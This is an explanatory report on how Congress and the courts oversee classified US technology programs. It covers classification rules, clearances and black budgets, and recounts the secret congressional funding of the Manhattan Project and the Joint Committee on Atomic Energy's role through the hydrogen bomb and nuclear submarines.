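# Legislative and judicial oversight of classified technology programs in the United States

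## How secret government programs are overseen

The United States government keeps a large amount of information secret because officials judge that releasing it would harm national security. Much of it concerns technology, including weapon designs, spy satellites, code-breaking and, since 2026, tests of how well the most capable artificial intelligence models can attack computer systems. Voters cannot reward or punish officials for programs they have never heard of, so the job of holding those officials to account falls to a small number of legislators and judges. Their powers depend on rules about who may classify information, who may see it, and what people may do after seeing it.

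### Who may classify information

Classified information is information that the executive branch has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed, and may show only to people it has cleared. Presidents have written most of the rules by executive order, a directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a legal overview by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, traces the practice to 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt issued an order protecting information about military and naval installations. Roosevelt cited a specific statute as his authority. Later presidents have also cited the Constitution, and a power that comes from the Constitution is harder for Congress to limit.

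The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on how far Congress could limit the president's authority to classify information. It has remarked that this authority comes mainly from the president's role as commander in chief and exists without any grant from Congress, but also that Congress could write its own classification procedures. Presidents act on the view that their authority does not depend on Congress. A 2017 spending law required the executive to give Congress 30 days' notice before creating a new special access program, which is a classified program with tighter access limits than its classification level alone would require. Donald Trump signed the law but said in a signing statement that he expected to give the notice in most cases and would interpret the requirement consistently with his constitutional authority.

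Congress has legislated a full secrecy regime for only one subject, nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act makes certain nuclear information, called Restricted Data, secret from the moment it exists. Secrecy for nearly everything else still rests on executive order, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University pointed out in September 2026 in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

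The order now in force is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under it, an official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has written authority to classify, which runs from the president down through agency heads to named subordinates.
2. The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls into a listed category. The categories include weapons systems, intelligence methods, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security."
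4. The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Officials classify information by how much harm its disclosure could be expected to cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

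These rules are sound as written, but everyone who enforces them works for the executive branch. Someone who already has lawful access to a document may challenge its marking inside the agency and then appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, whose decisions the president can change. An outsider has no right to sue under the order. The number of classification decisions also makes close policing hard to imagine. The last government-wide count, cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recorded 58,501 original decisions to classify in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone copied or summarized existing secrets into a new document and carried the marking over. The government has published no such total since, because the agencies' figures were too poor to use.

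### Clearances and need to know

A security clearance is a finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. To see specific information, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need that information for official work, a requirement known as "need to know." About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), but almost none of them would have been allowed access to a given special access program.

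Members of Congress, the president, Supreme Court justices and other federal judges appointed by the president do not need security clearances. The Constitution sets the qualifications for these offices, and an investigation that could disqualify an elected senator would in effect add another qualification. It would also let the executive branch vet its own overseers. Congress has written the exemption into statute.

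Members of Congress must still have a need to know, which the executive order defines as "a determination within the executive branch." An agency can therefore withhold information about a program from a senator even though the law treats the senator as trustworthy. In practice, agencies give each committee what it needs to oversee the programs in its charge, and members of other committees receive much less.

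Congress also restricts its own members' access to classified material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), when a representative who does not sit on the House intelligence committee requests access, the committee may grant it in full or in part, offer only a briefing, or refuse. The committee also decides whether the representative may take notes or bring an aide with a security clearance. The House Armed Services Committee has a more open rule, under which any representative may ask to see its classified material.

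Congressional staff must go through a background investigation because they hold no constitutional office. A House member may have no more than two cleared aides in their personal office, and those aides may not hold the extra access required for information about intelligence sources and methods. Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees. House aides cannot receive interim clearances while they wait. In fiscal 2019, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret clearances took an average of 172 days, about a quarter of a representative's two-year term.

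The security clearances held by congressional aides affect how well Congress can oversee secret programs. Legislators are generalists with little time, and they depend on aides to read the documents and notice what is missing from them. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that aides often lack sufficient clearance and that this weakens oversight. The problem is worst for members outside the committees responsible for a subject, because committee staff can hold higher clearances.

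### Congress's control of money

Congress's oldest means of overseeing secret programs is its control of the budget. Article I of the Constitution forbids the government to draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. The same sentence requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money." In principle, Congress can cut off funding for any program, and the public can see how the money was spent.

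Oversight is weaker when a program is secret. Legislators can vote against a program only if they know which budget line pays for it, and the Congressional Research Service (2007) found that intelligence programs were largely contained, but not identified, within the Defense Department's budget. Spending whose amount or purpose is hidden from the public and most legislators is called the black budget.

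In 1967 a voter named Richardson wrote to the Government Printing Office for the accounts that the Constitution requires the government to publish, and the Treasury sent him its standard statement. He wrote back to ask whether the statement could be accurate, given a 1949 law that let the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) account for its spending "solely on the certificate of the Director." The Treasury offered nothing more, so he sued. He argued that without the CIA's figures he could not follow what Congress and the president were doing, or vote intelligently.

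Richardson lost by five votes to four in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Richardson* (1974). The majority did not decide whether the secret accounts were constitutional. It held that he had no standing, or right to bring the case, because he had not shown a direct injury of his own, only one he shared with every member of the public. Under that reasoning, no voter can sue over secrecy that harms all voters equally. The appeals court had focused instead on the problem that a taxpayer cannot challenge an appropriation he knows nothing about. The Supreme Court's ruling leaves the duty to publish accounts to Congress, which the courts have treated as having the power to define what the constitutional clause on accounts requires.

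### Committees' power to demand information

Congressional committees can hold hearings, take sworn testimony in private depositions, and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) treats this oversight as part of legislating, because Congress has to learn whether its laws work as intended. The details of these powers differ by committee, and Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide for those facing investigation, charts them separately for each chamber.

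A subpoena is less effective against the executive branch than against a company. Presidents claim executive privilege, a right to keep some internal matters from Congress. The House or Senate can vote to hold a defiant official in contempt, but the prosecutor who would have to bring the criminal charge works for the same president as the official.

Both chambers' rules let their intelligence committees vote to publish classified information in the public interest. Before publishing, the committee must notify the president, who has five days to object formally. If he does, the question can go to the full chamber. As of 2023, the Congressional Research Service could find one use of the House procedure, in 2018, for a memorandum by the committee's chairman about surveillance during the 2016 election campaign. The president agreed to declassify it, so the House did not have to vote. An earlier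 Senate committee investigating servicemen missing from the Vietnam War considered the same approach but decided against it. The committee would have needed to identify the documents in advance, possess them, and then win a vote of the whole Senate. Its members instead wrote to President George H. W. Bush, who ordered the release.

A committee can, with effort, publish information it already holds, but this power does not help it reveal information it does not know to ask for.

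### The courts and the Freedom of Information Act

Courts can order the government to disclose information, but only when somebody brings a case. These cases usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which presumes that federal agencies' records are open to anyone who asks. Its exemptions include records that an executive order requires agencies to keep secret for reasons of national defense or foreign policy.

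At first, the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for classified records gave judges almost no role. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Congress had chosen to follow the executive branch's decisions about what was secret, and that courts had to honor that choice. Congress then amended the law to require that exempt records be *properly* classified under an executive order, and judges now decide for themselves whether the agency has applied the exemption correctly.

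A judge reviewing the government's refusal to release a record may examine it in camera, meaning in private. The examination is usually also ex parte, meaning that the judge hears from only one side, because showing the record to the person who requested it would disclose the information in dispute. American judges are used to having opposing lawyers test each other's claims, but here the government's account of the likely damage goes untested unless the judge has the knowledge and willingness to test it. Judges have tended to defer to the government. In an ordinary lawsuit, the government can go further and invoke the state secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of a case because disclosure could harm national security.

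Agencies have other ways to withhold records. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency may classify a document after someone has requested it, if the document has never been released and a senior official takes part in the decision. In July 2026 the Pentagon also asked Congress for broad authority to withhold unclassified records from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

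### Five questions for any secret program

Democratic accountability, for a secret program, means that people outside the executive branch can find out what it is doing, check what they hear, and change it, and that voters can eventually judge everyone involved. Five questions break this down:

1. Who outside the executive branch was told?
2. When were they told?
3. Could they verify what they heard?
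4. Could they act on it?
5. Could voters ever judge the result?

Oversight of a secret program depends on whether overseers are told about it, can verify what they are told, and can act on it. A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. Briefing two committee chairs counts as telling someone, but if the briefing comes after the money is spent, the power to refuse funding is worth little. Because the officials who give briefings usually run the program, verification also requires documents, staff with the right clearances, and ideally an expert independent of the agency. Secrecy also limits how legislators can act. Every House member must swear an oath of secrecy before seeing classified material, and a legislator who has sworn secrecy can still vote against a budget line but cannot explain the vote to constituents.

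Officials normally set classification to expire within 10 years, but they may set it for up to 25 years, and longer for some material. At least twelve House elections and six presidential elections take place in 25 years, and by then most of the people responsible have left office.

### What might be classified about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some facts about it are already secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and for setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The ordinary classification rules easily cover test results and thresholds, since the government produces them. Training methods are harder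 to classify, as are measurements of how much faster a laboratory improves its models when AI does part of the work. Both would be valuable to a rival state, and *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. But these facts mostly originate inside private companies, and an official can classify only what the government owns, commissioned or controls. A government contract could allow officials to classify them. Without one, a company's own findings stay outside the classification system, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information no matter who produced it. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover these findings either, because it applies to the records of federal agencies, so a company can keep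 them from the public even if they are not classified.

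## How the atomic bomb was paid for without telling Congress, 1940 to 1945

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which protects secrets about the atomic bomb, in 1946, after the United States had built and used the weapon. During the war, secrecy about the bomb rested on the president's authority and the Army's own rules, and it applied to Congress too. Legislators appropriated about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, the program that built the bomb, but only seven of the 531 members knew what the money was for.

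### Money that needed no new vote

In November 1939 the Uranium Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising Franklin Roosevelt, recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. Its report already listed a bomb as a possibility, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account released by the government in August 1945. The recommendation led to the first federal spending on atomic research, $6,000 in February 1940 (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Because the committee worked inside the Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory with an ordinary budget, Congress was paying for this research without knowing it, according to Pry's *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (2010), a history written for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

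On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research office, met Roosevelt to discuss the possible cost and length of a bomb project. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the country could build a bomb, and at what price, but to come back before starting production. According to Atomic Archive, Roosevelt also indicated that he could find a way to pay for the work. In practice that meant using wartime money that Congress had left to the president's discretion. In December, according to Smyth, a Budget Bureau official attended a meeting about the next stage, research and pilot plants, which Bush expected to cost four or five million dollars. The president's budget office therefore knew about the project more than two years before anyone in Congress was briefed.

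Factories would cost far more than that. Bush thought the Army should take over once full-scale construction began, and in June 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers began organizing a new Manhattan District to do the work. The Corps knew how to build large plants and had a large budget that Congress described very loosely. In a 1941 appropriation act published by GovInfo, the entry for "Engineer Service, Army" is a heading followed by a single sum, $61,118,970. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that his plans had changed too quickly for regular budgeting. The War Department gave him money it already had, as he needed it, without having to ask Congress.

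Groves wanted every worker to know only what the job required, and he applied the same rule to Congress. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes him as holding that nobody should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position." Today's need-to-know rule works the same way. But Groves could keep legislators out only until he needed new money from them.

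### The briefings of February and June 1944

By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July, more than they could take from existing funds. They consulted Roosevelt, who told Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall and Bush to brief the leaders of both parties in each chamber.

On February 18, Stimson, Bush and Marshall went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, where John McCormack, the majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the minority leader, joined them. Stimson described the project's history, what it had cost and what it would cost to finish. Bush explained the science and the likely power of the weapon, and Marshall described how atomic bombs might fit into the strategy for winning the war.

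Rayburn, McCormack and Martin agreed without reservation, and also agreed to keep their colleagues from finding out. According to Groves's memoirs, which Pry quotes at length, the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance how it would insert its requests into the spending bill, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few appropriators that they had discussed the requests with Stimson and Marshall, and that nobody should question the requests. Other members would hear "only the most general reasons" for the special treatment.

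Stimson then briefed four senators in June: Alben Barkley, the majority leader; Wallace White, the minority leader; Elmer Thomas, chairman of the appropriations subcommittee for the military; and Styles Bridges, its senior minority member. Marshall was away, to Stimson's great disappointment, and the War Department's budget officer, Major General George Richards, took his place. Stimson recalled that the senators promised to help, to "keep absolute silence" and to prevent public discussion.

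The reporter Catie Edmondson published an investigation of the funding in the New York Times in January 2024. In an interview with Statecraft, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she said that one senator was invited to one of these meetings by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in a memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting. Rayburn said later that he had never heard of Bush.

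Accounts differ on how many legislators knew. Statecraft's introduction to the interview gives eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight" and then "the seven." An expert quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* mentions only "one or two key senators." The official history names three representatives and four senators, Pry counts the same seven, and none of these accounts names an eighth. Seven is the best figure for members who received the full briefing, though others in Congress knew that a very expensive secret project existed.

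### How the $800 million passed

According to Edmondson, Congress approved $800 million for the bomb in 1944 under the heading "Expediting Production," which suggested faster output of ordinary munitions. The accompanying committee report contained general language about modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item. One senator objected to another provision in the bill because he thought it was unrelated to military spending. In the hearings, members argued over topics such as the training of cadets.

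She could not tell whether the leaders had quieted their colleagues in advance or whether nobody had noticed the line. Both are plausible, since the plan Groves described required only a few people on the Appropriations Committee to cooperate.

The historian Barton Bernstein complained that Edmondson's article contained errors and mostly reported things scholars had long known. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes his critique with approval. The official history gives the names and dates of the two briefings, but the $800 million figure depends on Edmondson's work. That figure deserves a little caution, although it is consistent with the project's own estimate of "at least" $600 million.

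The best evidence of what ordinary appropriators knew is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, which Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, sent to Stimson on February 25, 1945. Patterson called it "a constant problem" to get the money from Congress while protecting the secret. He wrote that the funds had come from the appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and Expediting Production. When the department wanted more, he and Marshall had testified off the record to the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They had mentioned the project "in a general way" and explained that it was the reason for the large sums under those two headings.

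The members of that subcommittee knew that the Army was hiding a large project inside two budget lines, but not what the project was. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and told it not to ask why, and that the committee had asked only whether a billion would be enough. The story has probably been embellished in retelling, but Patterson's account of the closed sessions makes something like it believable.

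Patterson's own latest appearance, about two weeks before he wrote, had gone much the same way. He and Richards had asked another House subcommittee, which handled requests for extra money during the year, to let them move other War Department funds into Expediting Production. They said the project was extremely secret, the president had directed it and it was most important to winning the war. When asked about cost, they said they had spent $1.2 billion so far, but they declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection.

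By Groves's count, the project received about $2.3 billion in all and had spent $2.191 billion by the end of 1946. Atomic Archive gives roughly the same total, $2.2 billion, for the end of the war, so one of the two dates is probably imprecise. Whichever date is right, the project had spent more than half of the money by the time Patterson wrote his memorandum, five months before the first test of a bomb.

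### Truman's inquiry

Two legislators outside the group of seven came close to forcing a real examination. One was Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, who chaired a special committee investigating the national defense program. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to look into a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. This was the Hanford plant, which made plutonium for the bomb. A Spokane newspaper also printed the item, and the wire services picked it up before the Office of Censorship had it withdrawn.

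Stimson persuaded Truman to leave the matter until after the war. Patterson put it more bluntly in his memorandum, writing that the committee had decided to visit the site and "We declined to permit such a visit." Truman was in an unusually good position to press the point, because his committee existed to find waste in this kind of spending. But he had only a rumor about a large building site, and Stimson could tell him that national survival was at stake, a claim Truman had no means of judging.

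Truman had tried to investigate the project as a senator, but he still did not learn about the bomb when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson briefed him only after Roosevelt died on April 12 and Truman became president.

### Engel's objections and the trip to Oak Ridge

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to put off. He regularly visited military sites to look for waste and, according to Thomas's memoir, paid for the trips himself. The Army was separating uranium for the bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Engel noticed the project because the Army would not let him into the site or tell him why. Patterson talked him out of a visit around the end of 1943.

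A year later Engel came back angry, and on February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, a New York Republican on the Appropriations Committee, along with another member, Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told the three congressmen that this was the Army's most secret and most important project, that Bush and other highly qualified people backed it, and that the country's most capable companies were building it. He also said that he did not know the nature of the project himself. If that was true, he could not have explained it to the appropriators he had been asking for money.

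Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was doing with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The subcommittee's report was due for debate on the House floor the following Wednesday, and the department had to decide by Tuesday night what to show Engel. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to the department, suggested a rough breakdown of costs for land, roads, housing and industrial plants. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being."

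Engel wanted to see Oak Ridge as well. Stimson and Taber persuaded him not to object on the floor, but had to promise him a visit to some of the project's outside installations. Patterson had meanwhile suggested taking a small party of legislators to the main sites, with the congressional leaders choosing members of "outstanding discretion and reliability." On April 10 Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen," according to the official history's source.

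Truman, now president, approved the visit, and it took place in May. Rayburn helped choose five members of the House Appropriations Committee: Engel, Taber, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder and Clarence Cannon, the chairman. They spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves and the officer who ran the Manhattan District. They came home satisfied that the Army had spent the money well and ready to support the next year's request. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel himself thought, and advises some caution about Groves's recollections. No senators made a comparable trip until after Japan surrendered.

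Engel got further than anyone else in Congress who had not been briefed, by threatening to speak in public. The department could refuse questions in a closed room without consequence, but it could not risk an argument on the House floor three days later, so it offered him figures and then a tour. From these he could confirm that the Army had built real factories and had not wasted money on housing, but not whether the factories would produce a working weapon or whether the country needed one. By then, the test in New Mexico was about two months away.

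### Leaks and Soviet espionage

Officials kept Congress out because they feared that information would reach the enemy, but the project had trouble controlling information anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites a newly declassified volume of the project's history that records more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorized disclosure. Most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, but investigators also found about a hundred instances of suspected or actual espionage.

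Of those outside the project, the Soviet Union learned the most about it. By February 1943, a year before House Speaker Sam Rayburn heard anything about the bomb, American counterintelligence agents knew that people at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information through Communist Party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. By April 1944, a Soviet agent had also obtained considerable technical information from the project's laboratory in Chicago. The most valuable material came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, were spying. The project's security staff did not discover the espionage at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

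Telling more legislators would probably have added little risk of a leak. A subcommittee would have added a handful of people to the roughly 120,000 the project employed when Patterson wrote. Most of those workers did not know what they were making, so the scientists are a better comparison. They understood the work, and some of them passed information about it to a foreign government. No source describes a member of Congress doing anything like that.

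One of the seven may have talked to the press, though. Rayburn told a historian, in a story Edmondson repeats, that he saw one of the briefed members with a reporter and noticed that the member looked guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not. The Office of Censorship had already asked every editor and broadcaster, in June 1943, to avoid mentioning atomic energy, uranium and several related subjects. Compliance was voluntary, but the system mostly worked. Telling politicians was therefore risky, but a careless remark to a reporter could still be kept out of print.

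The secrecy succeeded against Germany and Japan, the enemies the project's leaders had most wanted to keep uninformed. Those leaders uncovered no Axis espionage during the war. Congress's ignorance may have helped, but it is hard to see how much, given how many other people knew something about the project.

### Did the seven leaders' consent count?

Bush defended the arrangement in a 1949 book, which Pry quotes. He argued that members of Congress do not need to be specialists, because successful politicians are good at deciding whom to trust. Congress had put billions into the bomb, he said, because its members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. Pry adds that the circumstances were exceptional, because the country was at war and the scientists who began the work feared that Germany was ahead. As late as early 1944, Allied intelligence suggested that the Germans might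 be well advanced.

There is a good case for having told only seven members of Congress. All seven were elected, they came from both parties, and they learned the project's true purpose before approving the largest sums. If Stimson had told the whole House, the secret would in effect have become public. The president also could have told nobody in Congress and kept taking money from the Army's budget for as long as possible, which would have been worse.

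Bush's argument has a gap, because the leaders could trust Stimson to be honest and he could still be wrong about whether a bomb would work or what it should cost. Everything the seven knew came from people running the project. They could not ask their own staff, let alone an outside physicist, who could have told them about real disagreements. Leo Szilard, one of the project's scientists, testified to Congress after the war that Groves's strict separation of research teams had delayed a key discovery, and that "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." Groves believed the same policy made people work more efficiently. Szilard may have been wrong, but no legislator could weigh the dispute in 1944, when it still affected how the money was being spent.

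The leaders could have refused, so they were less helpless than critics sometimes suggest. Stimson came to them because he needed their help to get the next appropriation, and three private refusals in Rayburn's office would have caused him serious trouble. The leaders could also have asked for something in return, such as regular reports or a scientist of their own choosing, but the accounts of the meetings mention no such conditions. Still, refusing would have been very hard. After one conversation, the three men would have been rejecting a weapon that Marshall had told them could help win the war, and they could not have explained their decision to anyone.

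The leaders' consent also had no time limit. By the first test, in July 1945, the danger of a German bomb had faded and Japan had become the target. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) justified the weapon as a way to end the war sooner and save American lives. That may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a different reason from the race against Germany. The arrangement notified the leaders of budget requests but gave them no occasion to reconsider the project itself.

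The historian Garry Wills argues that the secretly funded bomb project became a model for later secret government. *Bomb Power* (2010), the Federation of American Scientists' review of his book, calls the thesis "not always clear or consistent." The narrower claim that the project's funding became a model is easier to defend, since later administrations also put secret programs under dull budget headings.

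Voters learned about the atomic bomb in August 1945, when the United States dropped two on Japan. The government gave Congress Smyth's technical account on August 12, and Congress soon set up a permanent committee to oversee atomic energy. Americans had voted for a president and a Congress in November 1944 without knowing that the project existed. By the next national election, in 1946, Roosevelt was dead and most of the money had been spent. Groves had commissioned a full internal history, the *Manhattan District History*, in late 1944. The Department of Energy has put all thirty-six volumes online, but parts of about a third of them are still classified.

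## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

In August 1946, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and gave its nine senators and nine representatives a legal right to know about the atomic program. The committee oversaw nuclear weapons and nuclear power for the next thirty years. It probably had more information and power than any other committee that has overseen a secret technology, and it used both mainly to expand the program.

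### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The first bill to advance came from the War Department and would have put atomic energy under a commission close to the military. The House Military Affairs Committee approved it in November 1945. President Truman then privately withdrew his support because the bill limited his power to remove the officials in charge, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service history of the joint committee. By then Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, was chairing a special Senate committee on atomic energy. His bill passed the House by 256 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

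The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned all fissionable material, such as the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, and every plant large enough to make a bomb's worth of it.

The Act also created Restricted Data, which it defined as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons," along with data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. This information was secret from the start and stayed secret unless the commission determined that publishing it would do no harm. Read literally, the definition covers a weapon design that a physicist works out at home without government help, which is why Restricted Data is often called "born secret." The government relied on that reading in 1979, when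 it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life in prison.

Legislators argued about patents and private enterprise but hardly discussed the joint committee, and the Act did not settle how the committee would send bills to the two chambers. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961 and later published *Government of the Atom* (1963), thought the drafters might have had the wartime practice in mind, when a few members had approved the bomb's funding in secret. They described those members as four committee chairmen, which does not match the records of the 1944 briefings, but the suggestion is plausible. If so, Congress responded to its wartime exclusion by making the small circle of informed members permanent and giving it legal rights.

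### What the committee could do

The Act required the commission to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. The committee insisted on hearing about decisions before they were final, so it could help make them. Because the duty was set by statute, it was harder for an agency to ignore than a rule Congress had adopted for itself.

The commission also had to report twice a year to all of Congress, including the 513 members who were not on the joint committee, but it published those reports. In July 1947 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told the leaders of both chambers that it could not cover several important parts of the program in a public report and was discussing them with the joint committee instead.

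Several other powers made the committee stronger than an ordinary one:

- **Exclusive jurisdiction.** Every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy had to go to the joint committee. Only the appropriations committees had a regular say in the same subject.
- **Bills in both chambers.** It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor. It usually sent identical bills to the House and Senate. When the two chambers passed different versions, the members who negotiated the compromise came from the joint committee too.
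- **Staff.** A 1946 law limited most committees to four professional and six clerical employees. The joint committee averaged about twenty, could hire its own technical experts and could borrow people from the agencies.
- **Waiting periods.** From 1951 the commission had to notify the committee before it shared restricted atomic data with another country, and then wait thirty days. Congress later applied similar delays to other decisions, including some long-term electricity contracts.

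Congress also expanded the committee's powers. A 1954 law required the Defense Department to keep the committee fully and currently informed about atomic matters, and every other agency to answer its questions about them. The same law required the commission to seek approval for new construction, and by 1963 the commission needed the committee's authorization for its entire budget. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) described this review as a way to "deal effectively with the critical problems" in the field.

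The committee took some time to use its powers. In January 1949 McMahon, who had just become chairman for the second time, told an audience in Detroit that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. He had helped write the words "fully and currently informed" two and a half years earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his remarks from a speech found in his FBI file. Green and Rosenthal called the committee relatively passive until late 1949. The Spectator (1967), comparing it with a new British committee, estimated that it had needed three years to become informed and influential.

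The committee's first large investigation, in 1949, lasted four months and examined charges of "incredible mismanagement" at the commission. The ten Democrats who wrote the majority report cleared the commission and praised its work, while six Republicans voted against the report, as Time magazine reported. The majority also disclosed that the supply of weapons in 1947 had "bordered upon complete inadequacy," so voters learned of the shortage only two years later and without any figures.

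### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than American officials had expected. The government then had to decide whether to start an urgent program to build a hydrogen bomb, known as "the super," which would be far more powerful than existing bombs. Several of the government's scientific advisers opposed the program.

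Members of the joint committee visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos to ask about the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that they came back enthusiastic for an immediate program at the highest priority, in a document published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. The commission added that some scientists had become "missionaries" for the project, while equally distinguished ones disagreed. It also warned that McMahon planned to call a special meeting of the full committee within weeks, and gave the committee's plans as a reason for the president to decide soon.

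In November McMahon sent Truman a long top secret letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, that addressed the opponents' arguments one by one. He calculated that a single super destroying 150 square miles would be equivalent to about 23 existing bombs. Opponents had suggested that development might take five years and had only a slightly better than even chance of success. McMahon replied that, according to his information, success was highly probable and could come by early 1952. He estimated the cost at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

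In 1944 the congressional leaders had heard only from the people running the bomb project. McMahon had visited the laboratories and knew that the experts disagreed, so he could challenge the official estimates. But he could not settle a dispute among physicists, and those who favored the hydrogen bomb seem to have persuaded him. The case for it depended partly on how many fission bombs the country already had, a number he had not known ten months earlier.

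Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed on January 31, 1950. The scholar H. L. Nieburg reported in 1962 that people credited the committee with the decision. That seems too generous, since a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, a Defense Department official and several leading physicists were pressing for the same outcome. The committee did make delay harder. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, not long after McMahon's target date, but the device used a design that scientists had found only in 1951, so McMahon had been more confident in 1949 than the physics then justified.

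McMahon opposed keeping the public out of the decision. He told Truman that the program would be impossible to hide because the government would have to buy unusual materials and build special reactors. The people of New York, he wrote, were "entitled to know" that a merchant ship could bring a Soviet hydrogen bomb into their harbor. He urged Truman to explain the issue in a speech to the United Nations. Truman announced his decision publicly, but the Joint Committee published background material, in *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), only after he had made it.

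### Nuclear submarines

The committee had more direct influence over the Navy's nuclear submarines. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of building their reactors, courted the committee's members from early on. After he briefed them at what Time called a "highly secret" meeting, McMahon said he was "both educated and pleased." In 1953 the Navy left Rickover off its promotion list, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate refused to approve any of the promotions on the list, according to Duncan's history of Rickover and the nuclear Navy, and the secretary of the Navy had to convene a new selection board.

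Members then began to influence what the Navy built. In April 1954, under strong pressure from the committee, the Navy added a second nuclear submarine to its 1955 building program. The *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine, went to sea in January 1955, and Rickover took the committee on a day-long cruise aboard it that March. In June two leading members, Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson, pressed for a nuclear submarine armed with missiles. The secretary of the Navy soon proposed one, even though the Navy's top officer thought other types should come first because missiles were still improving quickly.

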